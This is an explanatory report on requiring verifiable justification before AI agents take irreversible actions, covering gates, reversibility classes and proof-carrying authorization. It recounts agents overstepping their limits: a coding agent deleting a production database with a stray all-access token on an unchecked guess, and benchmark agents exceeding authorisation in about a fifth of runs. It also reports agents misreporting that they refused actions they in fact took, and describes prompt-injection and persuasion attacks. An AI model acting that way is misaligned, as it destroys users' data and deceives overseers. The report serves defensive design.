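# Requiring Verifiable Justification Before AI Agents Take Irreversible Actions

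## The proposal and the argument for it

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that acts through software tools: it runs commands, edits files, sends messages and moves money. Each request an agent makes to a tool is a tool call. Most tool calls do little damage when they go wrong. If an agent searches for the wrong page, for example, it can search again. But deleting a database, paying a stranger or posting a password on a public website may be impossible to undo, or undoing it may take more money and time than the people affected can bear. This report calls an action irreversible in either case.

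One family of proposals would bar an agent from taking an irreversible action unless the action comes with a valid justification artifact, meaning any object that someone or something other than the agent can check before the action runs. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) states the rule as "no high-stakes execution without a proof object" and specifies that an explanation in prose does not count as one. Other proposals call for a different object, such as a mathematical proof or a list of facts to look up, but they share the premise that an agent's account of itself is not enough.

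### From a request to an effect

A language model only produces text, so another program, called a harness, has to turn the text into actions. The harness gives the model a list of tools with their descriptions and checks the model's output for a structured request, which *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes as a request to execute a named function with specific parameters. It passes the request to a service that can carry it out, such as a bank, a mail server or a cloud storage company. The service checks the credential sent with the request, often a token (a string of characters that works like a key), and acts if the credential is valid. The result goes back into the model's input and influences the next request.

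Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat the tool call as the natural unit for security because it brings together many separate parties: the person who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the program that holds the token, and the service that receives the request. A valid token shows that the program is allowed to access the service, but not that the person wanted this particular action. Uchibeke describes the same gap by saying that AI agents "have passwords but no permission slips".

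A gate is a component between the request and the service. It holds the call, checks the artifact, and then allows or refuses the action. Several designs add a third outcome, sending the call to a human. In Uchibeke's system, the harness must wait for the gate's decision before the tool runs, and if the gate is out of service, the call is refused. Every call must also pass through the gate. Security engineers call this complete mediation, which means checking each access at the moment of use instead of relying on a broad permission issued at the start. The commit point is the last moment at which the gate can still stop the action.

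A gate moves trust from the agent to the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the check to be reliable. Uchibeke lists three requirements: the harness calls the gate, the gate applies its rules the same way every time, and nobody has stolen the signing keys. The proposal is attractive because none of these requirements concerns the agent. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that if no assumption concerns the agent, engineers can justify the trusted base once and then run any agent behind it, including one that a malicious web page has hijacked or one that works for the other party to a deal.

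### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try things out, when it hit a credential that did not match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

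To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave full access to everything in the account, including the ability to delete. The agent deleted the volume with one web request to Railway's API (the interface that other software uses), which Crane said took nine seconds. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the volume had the same name in staging and in production. This is consistent with the agent's reply when Crane later asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not verified the guess.

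Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume, and the newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) reports that Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate disaster backups off-site, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Abdelwahab also disputed Crane's complaint that every Railway token is in effect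 all-powerful. He listed narrower kinds, but conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. The loss was not permanent, but data recovered on Monday are of little use to rental staff who needed them on Saturday morning, so a sensible definition of "irreversible" has to mention time and cost.

Crane's project had safety rules in the instructions that the model reads before it starts work. The rule that the agent later quoted forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not apply. A better-worded rule might have helped by making such a request less likely, but it could not have blocked the request once the model had made it. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".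 Ciliberto and colleagues extend the point to training, which can raise the odds that an agent complies but cannot guarantee it.

In Uchibeke's experiment, people offered a $5,000 bounty tried to talk an agent into forbidden actions. Under a permissive policy, they succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, which the gate enforced, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts. This result is limited because a gate that refused nearly everything would also stop every attack, and the figure doesn't include how many legitimate actions were refused. Still, persuading the model didn't help the attackers when the gate made the decision.

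Crane wanted enforcement in Railway's API, its token system and the code that carries out deletions, because Railway's systems were the only place that every deletion request had to pass through, whichever program sent it and whichever token came with it. Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its dashboard, the web page for human users, 48 hours to change their mind. The API, which the agent used, had no such window. A gate inside Cursor would have been better placed than the dashboard's safeguard, but it would have had only a shell command to check, containing the word "volumeDelete" and a long identifier, with nothing to mark the volume as production. Railway's own systems could have identified it as production.

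The alternative is to isolate the agent. Ciliberto and colleagues run it inside an enclosure, the Airlock, which holds the money and documents itself and is the agent's only channel to the outside world. This also works, provided that no credentials are left where the agent can use them to bypass the enclosure. Railway now delays every deletion through its API by 48 hours and allows it to be undone, without requiring any justification. Where such a delay is possible, it is an alternative to the entire proposal.

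### How often agents exceed their instructions

A single bad Friday is little evidence of how often such incidents happen. Similar stories keep appearing. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. But news reports never mention the thousands of uneventful runs. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026, describes an experiment that counts both incidents and uneventful runs.

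The researchers began with 44 documented cases in which an agent had done something its user had not authorised, and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria, and one or more named actions that the user has not allowed. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum, but does not allow it to post there from the user's account. The researchers did not block the unauthorised actions, because they wanted to see what agents do when nothing stops them. The agent could complete every task without taking those actions, and could ask a simulated user at any time. Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) attempted every task once at each of two levels of reasoning effort in each of three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

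The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 15.4% to 23.7% across models. Among the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, the lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in the same OpenAI harness. More reasoning did not help, as the rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Agents also exceeded their authorisation in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task.

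In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or an inconvenient procedure, than under malicious text planted by an attacker (23.5% against 17.6%). A defence that looks only for attackers would therefore miss much of the overstepping. Agents also overstepped in 17.9% of runs where the forbidden act would cause direct harm and in 20.8% of runs where it would not. That difference could be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that agents held back when more was at stake.

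The 19.2% figure is not the rate at which agents misbehave in daily use. Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from known failures and deliberately added pressure, which raises the number. They also counted only the kinds of overstep they had named in advance, which lowers it, and stopped runs after about five minutes or 35 turns, so they could not observe problems that take days to develop. Because the count includes harmless oversteps, such as an agent reacting to its own pull request, it does not measure irreversible damage either. The comparisons within the experiment are more reliable than the overall figure. The comparison of reasoning effort matters most for the argument because it is evidence against the hope that models will stay within bounds if they think longer.

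Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This is a correlation, so consulting the user may not have caused the difference. Unlike real users, the simulated user was also always available and always knew exactly what it had authorised.

### Volume 17 and five kinds of artifact

The parts are easier to see in a smaller case than PocketOS. A company rents storage volumes from a cloud provider and pays for them even when they are unattached, meaning no server is using them. An operator tells an agent to delete volumes that have been unattached for 90 days. The agent looks through the account and proposes to delete volume 17, giving the reason that it is unused.

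Is it? Perhaps a server used it last week. Perhaps it holds the only copy of last year's accounts. He and Yu have a very similar example, an agent that wants to shut down a server because it "appears unused", and they would replace the phrase with a record that has five parts: the exact change, the state of the system at the time, the policies that apply, a rating of the risk, and the limits on what the agent may then do. (They call the record a Justification Proof, though it is not a proof in the mathematical sense.) For volume 17, the artifacts on offer are these:

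- A traceable permission links the deletion to a person who had the authority to order it and shows the limits that this person set, as Surapani and colleagues ask for every consequential action.
- A proof is a formal argument, which a small program can check step by step, that the deletion keeps a stated condition true; Ciliberto and colleagues require one with every call.
- Checked claims are the agent's reasons in the form of separate statements, about the target or the risk for instance, which a server compares with its own records, and in the design by Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, a false claim can block an action but a true one cannot add any authority.
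- A second approval is the consent of a person or system other than the agent, and He and Yu would collect several, from evaluators that look for different faults.
- A receipt is a signed, tamper-evident record of the decision or the action that outsiders can check later, something that *Right to History* (2026) finds missing from existing agent frameworks.

All of them depend on someone's records. Suppose the provider's log wrongly shows volume 17 as idle since the spring. The claims will match the log, a proof that takes the log as its premise will succeed, a second approver who consults the log will agree, and the volume will be deleted after passing every check. The log is therefore as much a part of the trusted base as the gate is. Zhu and Wang accordingly exclude a corrupted source of facts from their system's guarantees, and they forbid the gate to fill in a missing fact with the agent's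 own assertion.

### The argument in five premises

Advocates argue that a system should refuse an agent's irreversible action unless a valid artifact comes with it. Their argument rests on five premises.

1. *The system can tell which actions cannot be undone.* The gate has to put the deletion of volume 17 under the strict rule and leave a request to list the volumes alone. At Railway in April the same deletion was reversible from the dashboard and immediate through the API, so the name of an operation does not settle the matter.

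2. *What makes such an action acceptable can be stated in checkable form.* "Unattached for 90 days" comes down to comparing two dates. The operator presumably also meant "and nobody will miss it", which is harder to write down. Ciliberto and colleagues call the writing of such conditions a substantial task in itself, and they accept that enforcement cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing.

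3. *The artifact is evidence about the action, and not merely text that earns a pass.* An artifact is evidence only if it is more likely to pass the check when the deletion is acceptable than when it is not. In symbols, P(pass | acceptable) must be greater than P(pass | unacceptable), and the further apart the two are, the more a pass tells the gate. An agent that can write an equally convincing sentence in both cases has told the gate nothing.

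4. *The check covers the exact action at the commit point and cannot be bypassed.* Approval for volume 17 must not work for volume 71, and it must lapse if somebody attaches a server to volume 17 a minute before the deletion. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) puts this as a requirement that a complete and current justification authorise the exact effect at the moment it takes hold. A spare token in a forgotten file defeats the premise from the other side, because it opens a path with no check on it.

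5. *The harm prevented exceeds the cost.* Checks take time and computing power, somebody has to write the conditions, and the gate will sometimes make a false refusal, which means turning down an action that was in fact acceptable. Human attention costs the most. Ciliberto and colleagues observe that a person who must approve every action has lost much of the point of delegating.

The first four premises concern whether a gate can stop bad irreversible actions while letting good ones through. They could all be true of a gate that nobody should install, because the volumes hold nothing of value or because a 48-hour undo window would work as well with less burden. The fifth premise has to rule that out. All five can also hold for one kind of action and fail for another. A company might reasonably require an artifact before an agent deletes a volume, where the condition is a date in a log, but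 find no workable condition for a public apology to its customers, which is just as hard to take back.

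## Which actions cannot be undone

The first premise is that a system can tell, before an action runs, whether anyone could undo it. Taken strictly, hardly any action is beyond repair, given enough money and time. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise work in progress, therefore counts an action as irreversible if no compensation for it exists or if the compensation costs too much. (Compensation is a further action that makes up for the first, as a refund does for a payment.)

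Whether an action counts as irreversible depends on how soon it must be undone and on who bears the loss. Railway recovered PocketOS's data, but too late for the rental businesses that needed it. Whoever configures a gate has to choose both a deadline and whose losses to count. The sensible choice is to count the losses of the people affected, who are often neither the agent's operator nor the host.

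*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. The person or program that the agent acts for must already be able to write it back without anyone else's help. Finally, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

### Hard cases

A deletion with backups can meet all three requirements, but restoring the backup can itself do damage. Waghmare and Sufi edited a file through an agent's tool, added a later change as if from a colleague, and then restored the saved copy. In all eight such trials, the restoration erased the colleague's work. A more careful procedure compared the saved copy with both later versions. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs, but left the file unchanged when they were on the same line.

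If the backups are on the same volume as the data, as they were at PocketOS, the first requirement fails because deleting the volume destroys both. The delete request looks the same wherever the backups are stored.

A sent email fails the third requirement. Some mail services let the sender recall a message for a short while, but Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *GoEX* that nobody can unsend it after that. A leaked secret is similar, and Waghmare and Sufi put every deliberate disclosure in their highest class. That is clearly right for a medical record, but less clearly right for a password, which the owner can change within minutes, making the leaked one useless. The owner still cannot undo whatever a thief did in those minutes. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) calls this phantom compensation, meaning that the original effect is gone but an outside consequence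 of it survives.

If an agent is told to pay a seller $500, whether the payment can be undone depends on how the agent sends it. A cardholder can dispute a card payment for a limited period, and the bank may return the money, although a merchant who has already shipped the goods may then bear the loss. Once a cryptocurrency transfer has settled, there is usually no bank to appeal to, and only the recipient can send the money back.

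Small reversible steps can also add up to a permanent change. Suppose a backup system keeps the last 30 versions of a file. If an agent makes 31 small edits, the original is gone, even though a user could have undone each edit at the time. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. An agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and posts the summary to a chat channel. Each step is reasonable, but the posted summary may contain the key.

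Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky multi-tool workflows. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 before any harmful effect took hold. Cordon, which holds back external effects until it has examined the whole task, stopped all 45. The researchers chose the workflows for their risks, so the result shows that risky combinations of tool calls can get past a check on single calls, but not how often they occur in practice.

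### Lists and declarations

The simplest way to classify actions is to write a list. Waghmare and Sufi's list covers 536 tools from 20 servers (in this context, programs that offer tools to agents) and uses five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, as nothing changed | Reading a database | Act freely |
| R1 | Writing back the recorded state | Saving a version of code in Git | Act, then notify |
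| R2 | A further action at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3 | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nothing suffices | Sending an email | Never act without approval |

In the draft list, 62% of the tools are in R0 and 21.5% are in R4. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the list, 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample deliberately included every tool in R1 and R2, and the reviewer approved most of the AI's suggestions in batches, so the 51% agreement is not an accuracy rate. But because one of its own authors disagreed with about half of the sampled labels, the list is not ready to be the only basis for decisions.

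A tool's name is often not enough to tell whether its action can be undone. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and all three browsers lost unsaved text from a richer editor. Even reading can be risky, because a web address can carry private data to the site that receives it. The researchers replayed recorded agent runs, including 29 attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. A rule requiring approval before every write would have caught 18 of them. A guard that also required approval before web requests, once the agent had read data, would have caught all 29. In 1,209 harmless runs, though, the guard would have required approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run. Nearly all of those approvals would have been for writes, since the simpler rule would have required 1,895.

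Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use a more elaborate list, which records how to undo each tool's effects. Before a call runs, their program searches for a sequence of undo steps that would work in the current state and gives each step a score. A step that restores the earlier state exactly scores *w*, the list-writer's confidence in it, which can be at most 1. A step that only compensates in part scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), and an irreversible effect scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

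φ(sequence) = min φ(step)

The gate refuses any call that scores below 0.80 or has no complete undo sequence. Kang and colleagues tried it on six models doing simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. At the shop, the gate often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may be entitled to request. An irreversible action can be exactly what the user wants, so a gate needs a way to allow justified ones.

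In one version of the airline test, the researchers accepted only exact inverses. The airline's list had none, so the gate refused almost every change. The average score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the careful scoring did better than refusing nearly everything. A gate may also approve a call it should refuse if the list's writer forgets to record an irreversible effect.

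Tool makers can instead declare what their tools do. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting agents to tools, describes four hints that a server can attach to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. The hints are not guaranteed to be accurate, so a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete files with it. Many servers declare no hints at all.

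The hints are coarse even when they are set honestly. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints for 481 tools into their own classes, and for 118 tools the result differed from the class on their list. For 20 tools, the hints would have let a call through where the list required approval, and for 41 they would have required approval where the list let the call through. The hints also have no setting for "reversible at a price", which is where a refundable booking belongs.

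### Measures from reinforcement learning

Before agents had bank accounts, researchers tried to measure irreversibility in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an agent to avoid breaking a vase on its way across a room but still be willing to break eggs for an omelette. They subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward, based on how many situations the agent had put out of reach:

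d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state and b is the baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at the last step. R(b; x) measures how easily the agent could get from b to a state x, from 0 (impossible) to 1. The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states, so the formula gives the average loss of reachability. A simpler penalty that depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

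The choice of baseline also matters. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, since eating is irreversible. Their preferred combination avoided this, but they tested it only in small grid worlds where a program could list every state, which nobody can do for a company's cloud account. The average also gives every state equal weight, while a company cares far more about some than others.

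Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, used experience to estimate how reversible actions are. They defined an action's reversibility within K steps as the probability of returning to the original state in that time if the agent then behaves in the way most likely to get it back. Because this probability is hard to compute, they trained a neural network to predict which of two observations came first. If one nearly always precedes the other, the change between them is probably hard to reverse. An agent could then reject any action whose estimated reversibility fell below a chosen threshold.

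This method can classify an action as irreversible just because nobody has reversed it. If nobody at a company has ever restored a deleted volume, deletion will look irreversible in the records even if restoring takes one click. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that the method's fixed time window misses reversals that take longer, and that a single threshold works poorly in some situations. An agent in a simulated world can also make thousands of mistakes while it learns, which is not an option with production databases.

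### A model's judgement, and Anthropic's count

A language model can judge actions that no list covers, but the agent doing the task is a poor choice of judge. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that agents sometimes carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents received cancellation requests that could match more than one record. In one version of the test, the model Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after the cancellation had gone through.

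A separate model can instead judge which actions are irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used Claude to label 998,481 tool calls sampled at random from the company's public API. It found that 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

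If these figures are roughly right, a gate could leave more than 99% of calls alone, which supports the proposal. The figures' main weakness is that Claude did the labelling, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. Claude could read the conversation that led up to a call, but not facts outside it, such as where a hosting company keeps its backups. The researchers also could not link calls into sessions, so they would have missed the file that disappears after 31 edits. Other errors overstate the number of irreversible actions, because Claude could not always tell real actions from tests, and a payment labelled "irreversible" may have moved no money.

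The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was also less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%). More importantly, the figures for safeguards and human involvement cover all calls, so we cannot tell from them how many of the 8,000 irreversible calls had either.

The 0.8% is a share of calls, so at that rate an agent that makes 100 calls in a task would take 0.8 irreversible actions on average. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where many steps are file edits. The sample also covers only Anthropic's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic expects riskier uses to grow as agents spread to other industries.

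### Unknown actions

No list of actions can be complete, because an agent that can write programs can invent new ones. Waghmare and Sufi put every unrecognised call in R4. The Model Context Protocol similarly classifies a tool without hints as destructive and as reaching outside systems. This caution is justified partly because a user can retry a refused action but may not be able to undo the damage from a permitted one. It also keeps an agent from bypassing the gate, by accident or under an attacker's influence, by using an unlisted command to do something forbidden.

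The argument against stopping unknown calls is the number of false refusals. If unknown calls were like those in Anthropic's sample, only one in 125 would be irreversible, and the gate would stop the other 124 unnecessarily. Unknown calls are probably riskier than average, but unless they are far riskier, most of the refusals would still be false.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats an operation that its system has no description for as unsafe only if it may be irreversible. This is sensible but seems circular, because someone still has to decide which operations may be irreversible. One way to decide is to look at what the operation can reach. An unknown program that runs on a disposable copy, with no network connection and no credentials, can't damage anything permanent, so it can run freely. An unknown program that can write to live data or contact outsiders should count as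 irreversible until someone has classified it.

The first premise is therefore strongest for known tools when someone has examined the setting they run in, including its backups. It is weakest for general-purpose tools, such as a command line, and for harm that builds up over many tool calls.

### Making actions reversible instead

Patil and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the proposed action itself. Their system, GoEX, therefore lets the agent act and gives the user a way to undo the action afterwards.

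For databases, GoEX can hold a change open until the user commits it or rolls it back, which is reliable but slows the system down. Alternatively, a language model writes an undo command, and GoEX tests it on a small artificial copy of the database. For web services, GoEX looks up an undo command in a table, and if there is none, the model writes one. The system records whether the command worked so that, in its designers' words, the model can be "wrong at most once". One error may be acceptable for a message to a colleague, but not for a company's only database. Where no undo exists, as with email, GoEX limits the damage through permissions, for instance by letting an agent read messages but not send them.

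An agent's own state is easier to restore than its effects on outside systems. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment to an earlier checkpoint, and keeps notes on the failed attempt for the agent to use. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the state before every destructive action, but acknowledges that this may not help with sent emails, published messages or calls to other companies' services. Compensating for an action afterwards is not a sure remedy either. It is a separate operation that needs its own permissions and can itself fail (*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, 2026).

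Staging avoids some of these problems by holding an effect back. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The system makes the bookings at once because it can cancel them, perhaps for a fee, but it holds the email until all the actions are ready to become final. If the flight falls through, it cancels the other bookings and discards the email. In a test, it stopped all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. But staging still depends on each tool being classified correctly. If a developer had marked email as reversible, the system would have sent the confirmation immediately.

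Escrow delays a payment the way staging delays a message, with a third party holding the money until the agreed conditions are met. Soft deletion hides data for a while before erasing it. Each method delays the commit point, which helps only if someone discovers the mistake before then.

### Seven days for volume 17

Suppose the cloud provider keeps a deleted volume for seven days before erasing it, and the operator can restore it with one command during that time. The agent is told to delete volume 17 but deletes volume 71, which a live server is using. The server fails within minutes, someone investigates, and the operator restores the volume within the hour. A company that can tolerate an hour's outage doesn't need to demand a justification for the deletion. But an hour may be too long if the server runs a hospital's drug records, and in that case the seven-day delay can't replace a check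 beforehand.

Now suppose the agent deletes the correct volume, volume 17, but it holds the only copy of last year's accounts. Nobody will look for them until the auditors ask, perhaps in six months. This kind of mistake is likely to go unnoticed because the operator's instruction selects volumes that no server has used for 90 days, and few people will miss such a volume in the next seven days. The delay therefore gives the least protection to the volumes the agent has been told to delete.

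Keeping the data for 13 months would cover anything the company uses once a year, and if storage is cheap, this may be simpler than requiring an artifact. Seven days could also be enough if the volume's owner is notified, reads the notice and knows what the volume holds. Otherwise the company needs a justification before the deletion. Consent from someone who knows what is on the volume might save the accounts, but proof that the volume has been idle for 90 days would not, because the accounts have been idle too.

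The agent must also have no control over the delay. If it can shorten the seven days or erase a hidden volume immediately, it can still destroy the data without delay. The company may need a command that does this, for example to erase a customer's personal data today as promised. The gate then has to guard that command rather than the ordinary deletion, because that command is the irreversible action.

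## Showing that someone with authority asked for the action

A gate on the command that immediately erases a volume needs something to check, and the most obvious candidate is evidence that someone entitled to order the erasure did order it. The company then doesn't have to define what makes a deletion good in general, because the gate only has to trace this deletion back to a person.

It is easy to confuse identity (who is calling), permission (what the caller may do), and authority for the act (whether someone with the right to order it did so). At PocketOS, the agent's token established identity and permission, but not authority for the act.

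Common software for building agents also checks only which tools an agent may use. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that by default none has a gate that checks whether the values in each call, such as the amount and the payee, are authorised.

This gap leads to the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Suppose a stranger sends a user an email containing an instruction for the user's agent to forward a contract. If the agent obeys, it uses the user's rights to do what the stranger wants. Surapani and colleagues therefore record who passed authority to whom separately from where each piece of information came from. The inbox belongs in both records, since the agent may read it and anyone may write to it. Zhou and Zhang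 (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, apply the same distinction to trustworthy sources. A company directory can supply a recipient's address, but it has no authority to approve sending anything there.

### Making the requester prove its right

The idea that a requester should prove its right to act is older than language models. *Proof-Carrying Authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) describes a user, Alice, who wants to read a file on Bob's server. Bob's rules let Alice read it, but her request is signed with a cryptographic key that Bob doesn't know is hers. Charlie, a certification authority that Bob trusts, has signed a statement that the key is Alice's. Alice sends her signed request and Charlie's signed statement, along with a short proof that they entitle her to the file under Bob's rules. The server checks the signatures and each step of the proof.

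Alice has to find the proof herself because Appel and Felten chose a very expressive logic, in which organisations can define their own rules. As a result, no algorithm can find a proof of every true statement, although checking a finished proof is simple. This suits AI agents, which can search for a proof by any method, even an unreliable one, because a wrong proof will fail the check.

In *A Proof-Carrying Authorization System*, Bauer, Schneider and Felten (2001) built the idea into a working web server and browser. They renamed it "proof-carrying authorization" because it establishes what someone may do rather than who they are. In their example, a professor lets the students in one course see a page of exam answers after 8 p.m. A student's browser gets the rule from the server and a certificate of her enrollment from the registrar, then builds the proof from them. To stop a thief from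 using a copied proof, the server includes a secret identifier in the statement that each client must prove.

Two of Appel and Felten's definitions are enough for the case of volume 17. In their logic, a person or program "says" whatever it has signed and whatever follows from that.

A controls F ≡ (A says F) → F

A speaksfor B ≡ for every x, (A says x) → (B says x)

If A controls F, A can make F true by saying it, and can give B control of F by saying that B controls F. If A speaks for B, A can use all of B's rights.

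### Three steps to volume 17

Suppose the cloud provider requires a proof before it erases a volume. Three statements lead from the provider to the agent:

1. The provider's own rule is that the company controls the deletion of every volume in its account.
2. The company has signed a statement that the operator controls the deletion of volumes 1 to 100 until the end of the year.
3. The operator has signed a statement that, until Friday, the agent controls the deletion of any of these volumes that has been unattached for 90 days.

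The agent sends the second and third statements, its own signed request to delete volume 17, and a proof. The gate checks the signatures and dates, and looks in the provider's log to see whether volume 17 has been unattached for 90 days. If it has, the proof goes through:

company controls delete(17), and company says (operator controls delete(17)) → operator controls delete(17)

operator says (agent controls delete(17)) → agent controls delete(17)

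agent says delete(17) → delete(17)

For volume 71, which a live server is using, the proof fails because the condition in the third statement is false. For volume 130, the proof fails at the second statement. Even if the operator had named volume 130, the agent still could not delete it, because the operator cannot pass on control that the company never gave the operator.

The operator could also have signed the shorter statement "the agent speaks for the operator", but that would let the agent do anything the operator is allowed to do, a mistake similar to Crane's all-purpose token.

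The third statement shows that the agent is allowed to delete volume 17, but not that anyone wanted it deleted. The operator could instead sign an order to "delete every one of these volumes that has been unattached for 90 days." This order and the log together imply that the operator says delete(17), so the agent's own request is no longer needed. The difference between permission and an order matters more when an agent has wide discretion. A hijacked agent with permission to spend up to $500 could send $500 to a thief, which an order to pay a named seller $500 would not allow.

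### Mandates that can only narrow

Appel and Felten's logic is general, but a company needs a document that its staff can read and sign. One such document is a mandate, an authenticated statement of what a person or organisation has authorised an agent to do, and within what limits. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) specifies a mandate that names the person or organisation, the agent, the tools it may use, the permitted values for each parameter, any quota and the period of validity. For each tool, the mandate also sets whether a call that meets these terms runs at once, waits for a human or is forbidden. A call that no mandate covers is refused.

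An agent may pass part of its mandate to another agent, but each new mandate can only narrow the one before. The new mandate can drop tools, add conditions or end sooner, but it cannot change "wait for a human" to "run at once". Racioppi restricts the conditions to simple ones, such as number ranges and lists of allowed values, so that the gate can decide without a language model and produce a line-by-line explanation of its decision. The system is still under construction, and Racioppi reports no test results.

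A strict rule of this kind cannot express everything a manager means. In *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, Haryanto therefore adds a language model as a second stage. An accountable human writes the mandate, with exact limits and guidance in prose, and the agent cannot change it. A fixed program first checks the limits, and then the model reads the prose and looks for actions that fit the mandate's wording but not its purpose. The model can refuse an action or send it to a named human, but it cannot approve an action the program has refused, so an error by the model cannot extend anyone's authority. Haryanto has not tested this design either.

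### Permission from several parties

The chain for volume 17 starts with one provider, but some actions need permission from several organisations, none of which is in charge of the others. Hospitals that share medical records are one example. Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), in *JustAct*, propose a framework for such cases. The organisations maintain a set of shared agreements, and each can also issue policy statements of its own. Whoever wants to act must attach the statements that permit the action, which must meet three conditions:

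- They are valid, which in the policy language that Esterhuyse and colleagues use means that they do not together imply an error.
- They are sourced, meaning that the named authors really made them.
- They are based on an agreement that is currently in force.

In one example, Amy has written the rule "error if bob reads data1". If this rule is the only agreement, Bob has to attach it, and together with "bob reads data1" it implies an error, so he has no permitted way to read the data. If Amy has only stated the rule and Bob can rely on another agreement, he can leave her rule out. A party that wants to forbid an action must therefore get an agreement that either prohibits the action or makes it depend on that party's consent.

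For volume 17, the agreement could define deleting a volume without its owner's consent as an error. The agent would then have to get a statement from the owner and attach it.

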